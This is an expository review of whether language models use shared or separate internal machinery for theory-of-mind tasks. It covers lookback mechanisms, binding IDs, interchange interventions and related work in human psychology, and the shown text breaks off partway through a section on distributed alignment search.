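# Shared or separate machinery for social reasoning in language models

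## The question, the four tasks and the parts of the model

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs, knowledge and intentions to oneself and others. Psychologists have studied it since the late 1970s, often by telling a short story and asking what a character will do or think. Researchers now give such stories to large language models, which are neural networks trained to continue a text. The models often answer correctly, but a correct answer does not show how the model reached it. To work out what a character knows, wants, saw or now believes, a model has to keep track of which character each fact belongs to. An agent-binding representation is the internal record that links a character to what that character saw, did, wants or believes. Researchers do not yet know whether models use one such representation for every kind of social question or separate machinery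 for each.

### One story, four questions

Anna puts a key in a drawer and leaves the room. While she is away, Ben moves the key to a box so that she will not find it. Later Anna comes back and looks in the box.

The question "While Anna is away, does she know that the key is in the box?" tests knowledge attribution, which means judging whether a character knows a given fact. She doesn't know. "What was Ben trying to do when he moved the key?" tests intention reading, which means inferring what a character is trying to achieve by an action or remark. The story states Ben's reason, but a harder version leaves it out, so the reader has to infer it from his waiting until Anna had gone. "Who saw the key go into the box?" tests perspective taking, which means working out what a character can see or has witnessed. Only Ben saw it. "Where does Anna think the key is before she looks in the box, and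 where afterwards?" tests belief updating, which means revising what one attributes to a character when that character gets new evidence. Anna first thinks the key is in the drawer, then that it is in the box.

Swapping the two names throughout leaves the objects, the places and the order of events unchanged, but now Anna knows where the key is all along, she plans to hide it, she is the only witness, and Ben's belief changes at the end. A model that stored the events without storing which person each one involved could not tell the two stories apart, and would do no better than chance on any of the four questions.

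The belief-updating question needs both of its halves because Anna's belief matches reality after she has looked. At that point, a model with no record of Anna could answer "the box" just by giving the key's location.

Infants can track the content of a belief without tracking whose belief it is. In *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois (2020) replaced the original agent in a standard infant false-belief test with a naive one, and 16-month-olds attributed the beliefs to the naive agent as well. Earlier studies had found that by 9 months infants do not carry one person's goals and preferences over to another, so they seem to link these to particular people well before they do the same with beliefs.

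### The parts of a transformer

The language models in question are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors that reach it and adds the result to them, so every token position carries a running total from the bottom of the stack to the top. This running vector is the residual stream. If $x_{l,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $l$ and token $t$, then

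$$x_{l+1,t} = x_{l,t} + a_{l,t} + m_{l,t}$$

where $a$ is what the layer's attention heads add and $m$ is what its MLP neurons add. An attention head moves information between positions. It weighs the current token and every earlier one for relevance, and copies a mixture of what those positions hold into the current one. An MLP neuron (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron) works within a single position: it responds to a certain pattern in the vector there and adds a vector of its own in proportion to the response. At the last token the model converts the residual stream into probabilities for the next token, which after a question about the key might be "drawer" or "box".

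A vector of several thousand numbers can hold many pieces of information at once. A single piece often occupies a subspace, a small set of directions that researchers can read or change separately from the rest. A direction is usually a weighted combination of many of the vector's numbers. A circuit is the set of components, such as attention heads and neurons, that together carry out a task.

Two kinds of experiment act on these parts. Ablation disables chosen components, by setting them to zero or to a replacement value, and researchers then look for what the model can no longer do. An interchange intervention copies an activation (the numbers present at some point in the network) from one run of the model into another, to find out whether the answer changes as predicted. When the copying is limited to a subspace, the new vector is

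$$x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{base}} + P\,(x_{\text{donor}} - x_{\text{base}})$$

where $P$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the subspace. Suppose the base run is the story of the key, stopped before Anna comes back, and the donor run is a version in which she stays and watches. If the subspace holds the link between Anna and what she saw, the exchange should move the model's answer about her belief from the drawer to the box, although the text in front of the model still has her leaving the room.

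### Three hypotheses

*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) addresses a closely related question, whether language models use the same mechanisms for theory of mind and for pragmatics, the understanding of what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Its "functional specialization" hypothesis is that a model uses different mechanisms for the two, and its "functional integration" hypothesis is that the mechanisms are substantially shared. The paper acknowledges that this is a simplification, since reuse of mechanisms probably comes in degrees and neither domain is necessarily uniform. For the four tasks here, it helps to split the integration hypothesis in two, which gives three hypotheses.

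The first possibility is that one agent-binding representation serves all social tasks. Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that nothing in a transformer's architecture forces this. But a network under pressure to compress what it learns may benefit from reusing one representation instead of learning several.

The rival view is that each task has its own circuit. Training rewards a correct next word regardless of how the network produces it, and each question has its own cues. A network can answer many knowledge questions correctly with a rule such as "a character who left the room does not know", but that rule doesn't help it work out why Ben moved the key. It could learn a collection of such rules without building a record of Anna that all the tasks use.

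The third possibility is a general binding device, not specific to agents, that feeds readouts specific to each task. A reader told that the red key is in the drawer and the blue key is in the box has to remember which key is in which place. This is called entity tracking, which means keeping track of which properties belong to which person or object as a text goes on. Anna's belief may be one more property tracked in the same way. This possibility is worth considering because Tsvilodub and colleagues found that disabling units chosen with social stories affected entity tracking about as much as it affected theory of mind.

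The hypotheses predict different results when researchers learn an intervention on one task and test it on another, and when they ablate parts of the model. In the table, "double dissociation" means that one ablation harms task A more than task B, while another harms B more than A.

| Hypothesis | Intervention learned on one task, tried on another | Ablation |
|---|---|---|
| One agent-binding representation | Works across the four social tasks; has little effect on matched questions about objects | Harms all four social tasks together; mostly spares questions about objects |
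| A circuit for each task | Works on its own task and fails on the others | Harms mainly the task whose circuit is disabled; pairs of tasks show double dissociations |
| General binding device with task-specific readouts | In the binding stage, works on social tasks and on objects alike; in a readout, works on one task only | In the binding stage, harms all tracking, objects included; in a readout, harms one task |

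Two of these hypotheses, a record for agents and a record for anything, predict the same results on every social task when the intervention acts on the binding stage. However well its interventions transfer, a study can distinguish the two only if it includes questions about objects.

A failure to transfer between tasks is also ambiguous. The model may use separate circuits for the tasks, or it may use a general binding mechanism that the intervention missed by targeting a readout late in the network, after the shared stage. A failure is therefore only weak evidence of separate circuits until researchers have tried several layers and token positions.

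A successful intervention can also mislead. The exchange described above changed the answer from the drawer to the box, but it would do the same if the subspace held nothing about Anna and only carried the word "box" to the output. Such a subspace would appear to transfer to every question whose answer is a location. One way to check for this is to try the intervention on a question with a different kind of answer. If the exchange makes the model represent Anna as having seen Ben move the key, it should also change "no" to "yes" when the model is asked whether she knows where the key is, whereas a subspace that only carried the word "box" would not.

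### What "shared" can mean

Two tasks can share machinery in at least four senses, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Two tasks may share a format. A model might mark characters by order of mention, with one code for Anna because she came first and another for Ben, and use this scheme both for who saw the key and for who wants it. If the codes for seeing and wanting lie in different sets of directions, an exchange learned on one task will not affect the other, even though both use the same scheme.

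Two tasks may share a subspace, meaning that the same directions at the same point in the network hold the link for both. The model can still read that subspace through different attention heads for each task. One head might fetch Anna's record to answer where she will look, and another to answer whether she knows. Ablating the first head would then damage only the first task, which would look like evidence of separate circuits to someone who ran only the ablation. But an exchange in the subspace itself would alter both answers.

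Two tasks may share components without sharing a subspace, because one attention head can move several kinds of information along different directions. The method of Tsvilodub and colleagues concerns shared components. The "units" they disable are single numbers in a layer's output vector. A direction is spread over many such numbers, so two unrelated directions can easily have units in common.

Two tasks may instead share only a function, with separate parts of the network carrying it out for each task. For example, a network could have one set of parts that carries out the step from "was absent when the fact changed" to "still holds the old fact" for questions about belief, and a duplicate set that carries out the same step for questions about knowledge.

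*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) makes a related distinction between matching behaviour and matching computation. It describes theory of mind as a mapping $f$ from observed actions $A$ to mental states $M$, and separates whether a person and a model arrive at the same $M$ from whether they use the same $f$. The paper gives the example of a lookup table that returns the right products without any procedure for multiplying. The paper compares people with models, but the distinction also applies to two tasks inside one model, where good scores on both do not show that the same computation produced them.

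### Theory of mind in people

Much of the design of these experiments comes from research on people, as does the doubt about whether theory of mind is a single ability.

The usual test is the false-belief test, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In its best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Ann moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look. Sally's belief has to be false because, if it were true, a child could pass by reporting where the marble is. Children typically begin to pass between the ages of 3 and 5.

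Saxe and Kanwisher (2003), in *People thinking about thinking people*, used the test to look for brain regions that respond to reasoning about minds. Twenty-five adults had their brains scanned while they read stories about false beliefs and stories in which they had to infer a hidden physical process, such as melting or rusting. Five regions responded more to the false-belief stories: the temporo-parietal junction on both sides of the brain, the anterior superior temporal sulcus on both sides, and the precuneus. The junction showed the effect most consistently, in 22 of the 25 people.

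These control stories contained no people and no false representations, so either difference might have produced the result. A second experiment tested both possibilities by adding "false photograph" stories, in which a picture or map shows something that is no longer true. For example, a photograph taken before Ben moved the key would still show it in the drawer. The junction responded more to false beliefs than to false photographs. Difficulty is unlikely to explain this, because people took slightly longer to answer the photograph questions (2.8 seconds against 2.6). The mere presence of a person did not explain it either, because the junction responded no more to stories about people's clothes and hair than to stories about objects. Researchers have since used the contrast between beliefs and photographs to study language models.

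The regions do not all respond in the same way. Saxe and Powell (2006), in *It's the thought that counts*, compared the attribution of thoughts with that of mental states that children understand earlier. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking*, a meta-analysis of imaging studies, reports their finding that the medial prefrontal cortex, another region in the usual network, responded as much to a person's appearance or bodily sensations as to the person's thoughts. It also cites work linking the temporo-parietal junction to perspectives in general, mental or not. Researchers disagree about whether the junction is selective for theory of mind. Mitchell, in *Activity in Right Temporo-Parietal Junction is Not Selective for Theory-of-Mind*, argues that the right junction is not, while Triantafyllou, Brown and colleagues, in *Distinct regions of right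 temporo-parietal junction are selective for theory of mind*, argue that it has one region for theory of mind and another for attention. It is therefore unsettled in people too whether reasoning about minds has its own machinery or relies on general-purpose machinery.

Psychologists have also tried to divide theory of mind by listing what its tests measure. *Systematic Review and Inventory of Theory of Mind Measures for Young Children* (Beaudoin, Leblanc and colleagues, 2020) collected 220 measures from 830 studies and sorted them into seven categories: emotions, desires, intentions, percepts, knowledge, beliefs, and the understanding of non-literal communication such as irony and lies. The scheme, called ATOMS (Abilities in Theory of Mind Space), divides these into 39 sub-abilities. Of the four tasks, knowledge attribution, intention reading and perspective taking each have their own category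 (knowledge, intentions and percepts, respectively). Belief updating has neither a category nor a sub-ability of its own, and fits best under beliefs. The studies covered the categories very unevenly, with about 76% measuring belief and about 4% measuring intention.

ATOMS classifies tests, so its categories are not evidence that the mind is divided in the same way. Beaudoin and colleagues warn that a single test may draw on several categories, and they filed each test under the one it seemed to fit best. One of their sub-abilities under knowledge is understanding that someone who could not see or hear something may not know about it. In the story of the key, the answer about what Anna knows therefore depends partly on the answer about what she saw.

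The argument that theory of mind is one ability starts from the connections between concepts of mental states. Montgomery, Tompkins and Feng (2024), in *The theory of mind construct in adulthood*, explain it with a false-belief story. An agent searches for an object because they want to find it, and looks in a particular place because they believe, from something they perceived earlier, that it is there. A reader therefore needs the concepts of desire, belief and perception to make sense of one action. On this reasoning, people who do well on one test of theory of mind should tend to do well on the others.

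Scores on different theory-of-mind tests mostly do not correlate. In a study by Katherine Warnell and Elizabeth Redcay, which Montgomery and colleagues summarise, the correlations between tests in adults ran from −0.115 to 0.125. Texas State University's *Lab Paper Accepted!*, a notice from Warnell's laboratory, reports that the measures were also unrelated in preschoolers and school-aged children. *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* gives an average correlation of 0.089, over 27 samples, between two of the standard tests, Strange Stories and Reading the Mind in the Eyes. The first asks people to explain remarks such as white lies, and the second asks them to name the mental state behind a photographed pair of eyes.

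Montgomery and colleagues gave five tests to 207 undergraduates and found correlations between them from −0.03 to 0.27. The highest was between Strange Stories and a false-belief test with nested beliefs (what one character thinks another character thinks). Those two and a test in which people describe moving triangles formed a single factor, which the researchers interpret as taking a protagonist's perspective. They conclude that theory of mind is not a single ability but has at least one coherent part.

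The tests are noisy, though, which pulls the correlations between them towards zero. Internal reliability in this study ran from 0.31 to 0.70, where 1 is perfect. The standard correction divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. For the most strongly correlated pair, with reliabilities of 0.48 and 0.69, this raises the correlation from 0.27 to about 0.47, still far below the 1 expected if both tests measured the same ability.

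Correlations between people also reflect only what varies from person to person, and no correction removes this limit. Healthy adults all have the concepts of belief and desire, and Montgomery and colleagues favour the view that adults differ in how fluently and consistently they apply them. A mechanism that works in everyone could therefore take part in all five tests and contribute nothing to the correlations.

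In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) model an adult's theory of mind as a small programming language with built-in terms such as "knows", "wants" and "thinks". Thinking about a particular situation is then like writing a program in that language. Every program uses the same fixed language, but two programs may have little in common and may differ greatly in difficulty, so weak correlations between tests would not be evidence against a common language. Their proposal describes cognition at an abstract level, and they leave open how a brain or a neural network would implement it.

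A separate line of work distinguishes knowledge from belief. Phillips and colleagues, in *Knowledge before belief* (2021), argue that knowledge is the more basic notion, whereas textbook accounts often treat it as true belief with something added. Knowledge is factive, meaning that one can only know what is true, and people can attribute it to others even when they lack it themselves. Someone who cannot see into a cupboard but watches Anna look inside can say that she knows what is in it, without being able to attribute to her a specific belief about the contents. Rakoczy and Proft (2022), in *Knowledge before belief ascription?*, review the supporting evidence that children track who has had access to an event before they track false beliefs, and reply that the claim holds for only some types of knowledge.

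If Phillips and colleagues are right, a model needs to store different information for the two tasks. To track knowledge, it may only need to mark whether each character had access to each event. To track belief, it must also store the outdated fact (in Anna's case, that the key is in the drawer) and keep it separate from the key's real location. Both kinds of information would still have to be tied to Anna, so the model could use the same method in both tasks to record which character the information belongs to.

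## How a model ties a character to a belief

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) examines how Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open 80-layer model from Meta, keeps track of who believes what in very simple stories. It follows the information from the first mention of a character to the final answer. In its account, a code marks a character as the first or second in the story, and this code is a candidate for the agent-binding representation.

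### Copying a vector from one run to another

The researchers' main tool is the interchange intervention. In an example story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. In the donor run, the model reads this story and the question "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?", and answers "beer". In the base run, the question is the same, but David replaces Bob in the story, so the right answer is "unknown". The researchers copy the residual stream vector at Bob's name in the donor story over the one at David's name in the base story, one layer at a time. If the answer changes from "unknown" to "beer", the copied vector holds information about Bob that the model uses.

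Repeating this for other tokens and layers shows where information travels, but not what the information is. To find that out, the researchers write down a candidate algorithm with named variables, such as "the position of the right answer in the story". They then make each exchange twice: once in the algorithm, on one variable, and once in the language model, on the vector that they think holds that variable. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of story pairs on which the two give the same answer:

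$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\text{LM}_{h \leftarrow h(d_i)}(b_i) = \text{Alg}_{A \leftarrow A(d_i)}(b_i)\,\big]$$

Here $b_i$ and $d_i$ are the base and donor inputs of pair $i$, $h$ is the vector in the language model, and $A$ is the variable in the algorithm. The bracket is 1 when the two answers agree and 0 when they don't.

The score depends on which variable the researchers choose as well as on the vector. The same exchange can score 1 if they predict that the vector carries the answer's position, and 0 if they predict the answer word instead.

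### The CausalToM stories

The method needs pairs of stories that differ in one controlled respect, and existing collections rarely allow this. For example, Prakash and colleagues note that a story about a flood and an open gate stops making sense if the gate stays closed. They therefore built their own dataset, CausalToM. Every story has two characters, two objects (such as a bottle and a cup) and two states (such as beer and coffee), and each character puts one object into one state. The names, objects and states come from lists of 103, 21 and 23 entries.

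In one version of the stories, neither character is aware of what the other does. In another, two extra sentences state who can observe whom. The prompt also states that a character forms a belief only by performing an action or observing it, and that the right answer is "unknown" if the character has no belief about the container.

The researchers tried 15 models on these stories and analysed the three that got more than 80% right in both versions: Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the larger Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct from Alibaba. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories, all of which the model answered correctly without intervention. Even a perfect score on 80 pairs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4%, at 95% confidence. Because the models and stories were selected for correct answers, the results describe only how successful models succeed. Gemma-3-27b-it,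 a Google model, got only 53% and 39% right on the two versions, and it may lack the mechanism or have a faulty version of it.

### What a lookback is

The central operation in the account is the lookback, in which a later token uses a stored reference to find an earlier token and fetch the information kept there. Attention heads copy the reference from a source token to two places. One copy, the address, goes to the token that holds the payload, which is the information to be fetched. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token where the model uses the payload.

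The match between pointer and address works through the attention weights. A head at token $t$ gives an earlier token $s$ the weight

$$\alpha_{t \to s} \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where the head computes the query $q_t$ from the residual stream at $t$ and the key $k_s$ from the residual stream at $s$, and $d$ is the length of these two vectors. The pointer contributes to the query and the address to the key. Both derive from the same reference, so their product is large, and the head attends to the right token and copies the payload forward.

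Prakash and colleagues suggest why training might produce this arrangement. A transformer processes the story before the question, and even a short story allows many questions. Labelling the facts and later retrieving the one a question requires takes less work than preparing an answer to every possible question in advance.

### One story through Llama-3-70B-Instruct

Suppose the model reads the story about Bob's beer and Carla's coffee and is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. The model gives each character, object and state an ordering ID, an internal code marking whether it came first or second among things of its type. Bob, the bottle and the beer are "first", and Carla, the cup and the coffee are "second".

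The model then finds the answer in two lookbacks. In the binding lookback, the token "coffee" holds copies of Carla's code and the cup's code as an address, and its own code, "second state", as the payload. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so copies of their codes reach the last token and serve as the pointer. This pointer matches the address at "coffee", so the model fetches "second state". In the answer lookback, the model uses "second state" as a pointer to fetch the word "coffee".

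| Layers | Token | What the vector holds |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | The characters and objects | Their own ordering IDs |
| 33–38 | "beer" and "coffee" | The IDs of the matching character and object, with the state's own ID |
| 34–52 | The last token | The ID of the right state |
| After about 56 | The last token | The word "coffee" |

The third row has the strongest evidence, because the intervention produced an answer that neither run had given. In the donor story, Carla first fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with water. Both runs ask what Carla believes the cup contains, and the answer is "tea" in the donor run and "coffee" in the base run. The researchers copied the vector at the last token from the donor run into the base run. The output should be "tea" if the vector held the answer word, but "beer" if it held only the code "first state", because the model would then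 look up the first state in the base story.

Copying the vector after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 pairs. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 consistently produced "beer", a word that does not occur in the donor story, so at those layers the vector cannot simply have carried the answer word to the output.

Another test examined the copies at the state tokens, using a donor story that had the base story's two sentences in reverse order. The researchers replaced the vector at "beer" in the base run with the vector at "beer" in the donor run, and did the same for "coffee". Because the words were the same, the swap changed only the order information, so "beer" now carried the codes for the second character and the second object. The model then answered "beer" to the question about Carla and the cup. The effect was strongest between layers 33 and 38.

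The address and the pointer both derive from the codes on the names themselves, so swapping those codes should change both copies together and leave the answer unchanged. Prakash and colleagues found no change in the answer. When they repeated the swap while holding the state tokens at their original values, so that only the pointer could change, the answer switched from "coffee" to "beer" for swaps between layers 20 and 34. These results are strong evidence that the model makes two copies of one reference, because a single copy would not explain why the swap changes the answer only when the state tokens stay fixed.

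When a question pairs one character with the other's object, the right answer is "unknown". The researchers swapped the two characters' codes while keeping the objects' codes and the state tokens fixed, and the model named the object's contents instead of answering "unknown". In these stories, swapping the characters' codes alone is therefore enough to change whose belief the model reports.

The main tests also worked when the researchers exchanged only a subspace of the activations. To find each subspace, they computed the main directions of variation in 500 stored activations, then trained a mask to select the few whose exchange best produced the predicted answer. An earlier preprint by Prakash and colleagues reports 14 directions for the test at the state tokens and 167 for the test at the characters and objects, out of several thousand.

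The account is less complete when a character doesn't know something. The published algorithm for these stories returns a state when the pointer matches an address, but it has no step that produces "unknown" when nothing matches. For example, Carla's code is "second" and the bottle's is "first", so there is no match. It is still unclear how the model gets from a failed match to the word "unknown", which is the part of the task closest to knowledge attribution.

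### When one character can see the other

If the text adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the right answer to "What does Bob believe the cup contains?" changes from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback for this case. The model forms a code, called the visibility ID, at the sentence that states who can see whom. One copy stays at that sentence as an address, and another goes to the question and answer tokens as a pointer. When the two match, the model fetches a payload that updates the observer's beliefs with the observed character's actions.

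To test this, they used a base story in which the character in question cannot see the other character's action and a donor story in which the character can. Copying the donor story's vectors into the base story at the visibility sentence changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the right state between layers 10 and 23. Copying the vectors at the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31 neither copy worked alone, but copying both sets together worked at every layer from 10 onwards.

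The lookback explains the gap well. In the middle layers, each exchange alone replaces only the address or only the pointer, so the two no longer match. However, a transfer spread over several layers could leave a similar gap, because halfway through neither place alone would hold enough of the information. The results do show that the visibility sentence affects the answer, that the relevant information reaches the question by about layer 31, and that the model depends on both places in the middle layers.

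Prakash and colleagues leave open what the payload is. They suspect it is the ordering ID of the observed character, which the model would then use to find that character's object and state. As evidence, they stopped the second visibility sentence from attending to earlier sentences and restored its access one layer at a time. Accuracy stayed low past the point where the characters' codes form (about layer 15), so the sentence seems to depend on something more from the earlier text, though they call their reading of this result speculation.

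In a story with two characters, the only person Bob could see is Carla, so a payload meaning "Carla" would give the same answers as one meaning "Bob is aware of the other action", and such stories cannot show which one the model uses. If the payload is Carla's code, perspective taking and belief rely on the same record of who is who, but if it only marks awareness, the model could handle the visibility sentence without that record. Adding a third character would distinguish the two possibilities, but none of the models that the researchers tried could reliably answer questions about visibility in three-character stories.

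### Other models and other stories

The same interventions gave matching results in the two other models, though at different layers. Limited computing power restricted these tests to whole vectors. The researchers also tested the Qwen model on stories with three characters, three objects and three states but no visibility sentences, and again found the binding and answer lookbacks.

| Model | Accuracy, no visibility sentences | Accuracy, with visibility sentences | What the researchers tested |
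|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95% | 92% | Whole vectors and subspaces; also BigToM |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88% | 97% | Whole vectors |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96% | 91% | Whole vectors; also three characters |

BigToM is a benchmark of more varied stories about true and false beliefs. Prakash and colleagues could repeat only some of their experiments on it, because its stories don't allow clean changes to one detail, and they call the results preliminary. In one pair, the base story's answer was "almond milk" and the donor, an unrelated story, had the answer "thrilling plot". Copying the donor's vector at the last token between layers 33 and 51 made the model answer "oat milk", the other state in the base story. Copying it after layer 59 made the model give the donor's answer. Both ranges are close to those for CausalToM. The three visibility exchanges also gave the same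 pattern as on CausalToM. Exchanging the visibility sentence alone worked up to layer 17, and exchanging the question alone worked after layer 26.

In both sets of stories, the last token holds the code of the right state, but the directions that carry it differ considerably. This suggests that the two sets share a format and a sequence of steps, but not a subspace. An exchange learned on one set could therefore fail on the other, even though both ask about beliefs. A failure on questions about intentions would therefore be weak evidence, by itself, that the model uses separate machinery for them.

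Newer models make mistakes that would be natural if they retrieved a fact for the wrong person. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) tested Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B on questions such as what one character thinks another thinks a third believes. With four levels of nesting, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's would have been correct for a question with fewer levels. When the model answered correctly, hiding the paragraph with the relevant event lowered the answer's log-probability by 12 to 17 nats, dividing its probability by at least 160,000. When the model mistakenly answered a question with fewer levels, hiding the paragraph relevant to that question usually had the largest effect. The study did not test for lookbacks, but it traces these errors to the choice of evidence.

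### From binding IDs to cells

The idea of an ordering ID comes from research on how models link things in a text, and most of that research isn't about beliefs. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models passages in which Alice is in the capital of France and Bob is in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the model gives Alice and France the same label, called a binding ID, and gives Bob and Thailand a different one. Under this proposal, the model answers a question about Alice by finding the country that has her label.

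They found that the model adds the label to the representation of the word. The activation at attribute $a$ in pair $k$ is roughly

$$\Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

where $f_A(a)$ stands for the attribute and $b_A(k)$ for the label, with a similar formula for the people. Averaging over many passages isolates the difference between two labels, and adding or subtracting this difference switches them. When they switched the labels on the countries in LLaMA-30b, accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now gave each person the other's city. Switching the labels on the people as well restored it to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

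The labels also carried over between tasks. Feng and Steinhardt erased the labels from passages about three people and three countries, which reduced accuracy to near chance (33%), and then added labels taken from other tasks. Labels from a task about coloured shapes brought accuracy back to 71%, against 88% for labels from the original task and 31% for random vectors. The labels that the model uses to link shapes to colours can therefore also link people to countries. The test is lenient, though, because mixtures of labels also work as labels, so a borrowed set only has to lie in the right subspace and be different enough to tell apart. Feng and Steinhardt also found one question-answering task in which the model used a different method, so the mechanism is not universal.

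Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) showed in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* that the labels largely reflect order of mention. They gave models lists that put coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and found a direction in the middle layers along which the boxes line up in that order. Moving the vector for Box Z one step along this direction made Llama2-7B answer that the box contained the stone, and moving it two steps gave the map, though steps sometimes skipped or repeated an item. Lists of goods sold or moved by named people gave similar results. Adding filler words at the start of the text moved every item to a later position but hardly changed the labels, so they record the order of the items rather than their position in the text.

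Order of mention is a less reliable guide in longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models and found that with 20 linked groups, the order code controlled the answer at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle. There the models relied more on finding the group by the word in the question and on using a direct pointer to the answer. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) also reports that in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct the order code works well at the edges and poorly in the middle. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) separates the order code from a word-based one within the queries and keys of attention, which is where a lookback would need them.

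Gur-Arieh and colleagues criticise the belief study for testing ordering IDs only in narrow settings. In a story with a dozen characters, a model might find Anna's belief partly by her name. An experiment that changed only her ordering ID would then underestimate how well the model tracks her.

A single order code also cannot represent several facts about one person. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts such as one in which Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. In Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, they found a small subspace arranged like a grid, with the order of people along one axis and the order of relations along the other. Berlin lies in the cell for the second person and the second relation. Moving an activation across the grid changed how strongly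 the model favoured a given attribute, and disturbing activations within the subspace lowered accuracy far more than disturbing them along random directions.

The grid's location in the model's activations changes with the subject of the text. Directions learned from texts on one subject can be used to decode texts on another with varying success. Adding an offset, the average difference between activations for the two subjects, improved the fit. Dai and colleagues interpret this as a consistent relation between the grids. But their formula computes a separate offset for each cell, and such offsets would move the activations to roughly the right cells even if the two grids were unrelated, so the improvement alone is weak evidence. Using one offset for all cells would be a stricter test. A similar comparison would also be worth trying on CausalToM and BigToM, whose subspaces differ although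 their codes appear to mean the same thing.

### The ordering ID as an agent-binding representation

A character's ordering ID meets one requirement for an agent-binding representation, since changing it changes whose belief the model reports. By itself, though, the ID doesn't link the character to a belief. Dai and colleagues found that boxes and objects received ordering IDs even in texts that stated no relation between them. The model links Carla to her belief one step later, when it copies her ID to the token "coffee". That stored copy, together with the state next to it, is therefore a better candidate for the agent-binding representation.

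Nothing about the copy is specific to people. It sits beside a copy of the cup's ordering ID, which is the same kind of code and takes part in the same lookback. Models also use such codes for boxes, and labels taken from coloured shapes also work when applied to people. Tsvilodub and colleagues damaged entity tracking by disabling units chosen with social stories. These findings favour a general binding mechanism over a record reserved for agents, but they do not rule out an agent-specific record, because every CausalToM story has people in it. A useful control would replace Bob and Carla with two machines that fill the containers, with questions about what each machine put where. If an exchange learned on the stories about people also worked on the stories about machines, the code would be general.

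The CausalToM stories also test less than the word "belief" suggests. Each object gets one state and keeps it, so a character is either right about the contents or has no belief about them. No character holds an outdated belief like Anna's after Ben moves the key. A model could answer every question by storing each object's true state and marking who had access to it, which is roughly what Phillips and colleagues describe as tracking knowledge. The evidence on false beliefs comes from BigToM, where the researchers could run fewer tests. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports that beliefs a text simply asserts reach the same place without a lookback, so the lookback is not the only way to a stored belief.

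Of the four social tasks, these experiments cover belief questions, and perspective taking appears only as a sentence that states who can see whom. The model never has to infer that Anna could not have seen the key move because she had left the room, revise a belief when a character gets new evidence, or work out why someone acted. The grid of people and relations suggests how one code could serve more than one task, because what Anna saw, wants and believes could occupy different cells along the same line. Dai and colleagues tested mostly plain facts such as birthplaces and jobs. Their closest test of mental states used texts in which people hate or dislike certain jobs, and these attitudes formed a separate group from the jobs that people actually held.

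Intentions are the hardest case for this account. The lookback finds a word that is already in the story, such as "coffee", using the codes stored with it. If the story does not say why Ben moved the key, no earlier token names his goal, so the model would have to infer the goal before it could store it with Ben's code.

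## Whether the belief machinery serves other contexts

The most direct test of sharing is to learn an intervention on one kind of question and try it on another. If the same directions control the answers to both, the two kinds of question share a subspace, at least at that point in the network. Most of the evidence comes from two July 2026 papers by Steele, Wen and Han. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (the "belief paper" below) compares questions about what a character believes with questions about what is true. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (the "companion paper") extends the work to paintings, hypotheticals and the past.

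### Searching for a subspace

Both papers use distributed alignment search, a training method that finds the subspace whose exchange between two runs best moves the answer to the donor run's value. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced it because earlier methods had to try one group of neurons after another, and assumed that each variable had neurons to itself. One of their examples shows how that assumption fails. A network with two neurons has to say whether its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1. The neurons hold

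$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ$$

and the network answers yes when $h_1 + h_2$ is above 1.8. Only the inputs 1 and 1 reach this, with a sum of 1.88.

Suppose the base run has the inputs 0 and 1, and the donor run has 1 and 1. Each neuron holds a mixture of the two inputs, so copying the first neuron's value from the donor run raises the sum only to 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer stays no. Rotating the pair of values back by 20 degrees gives two new axes, each of which holds one input. If the researcher copies the donor run's value along the first new axis and then undoes the rotation, the sum is 1.88 and the network answers yes.

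In a language model nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so the search has to learn it. The model's own weights stay fixed. The search adjusts $k$ perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix $R$, until copying along them makes the donor's answer as likely as possible:

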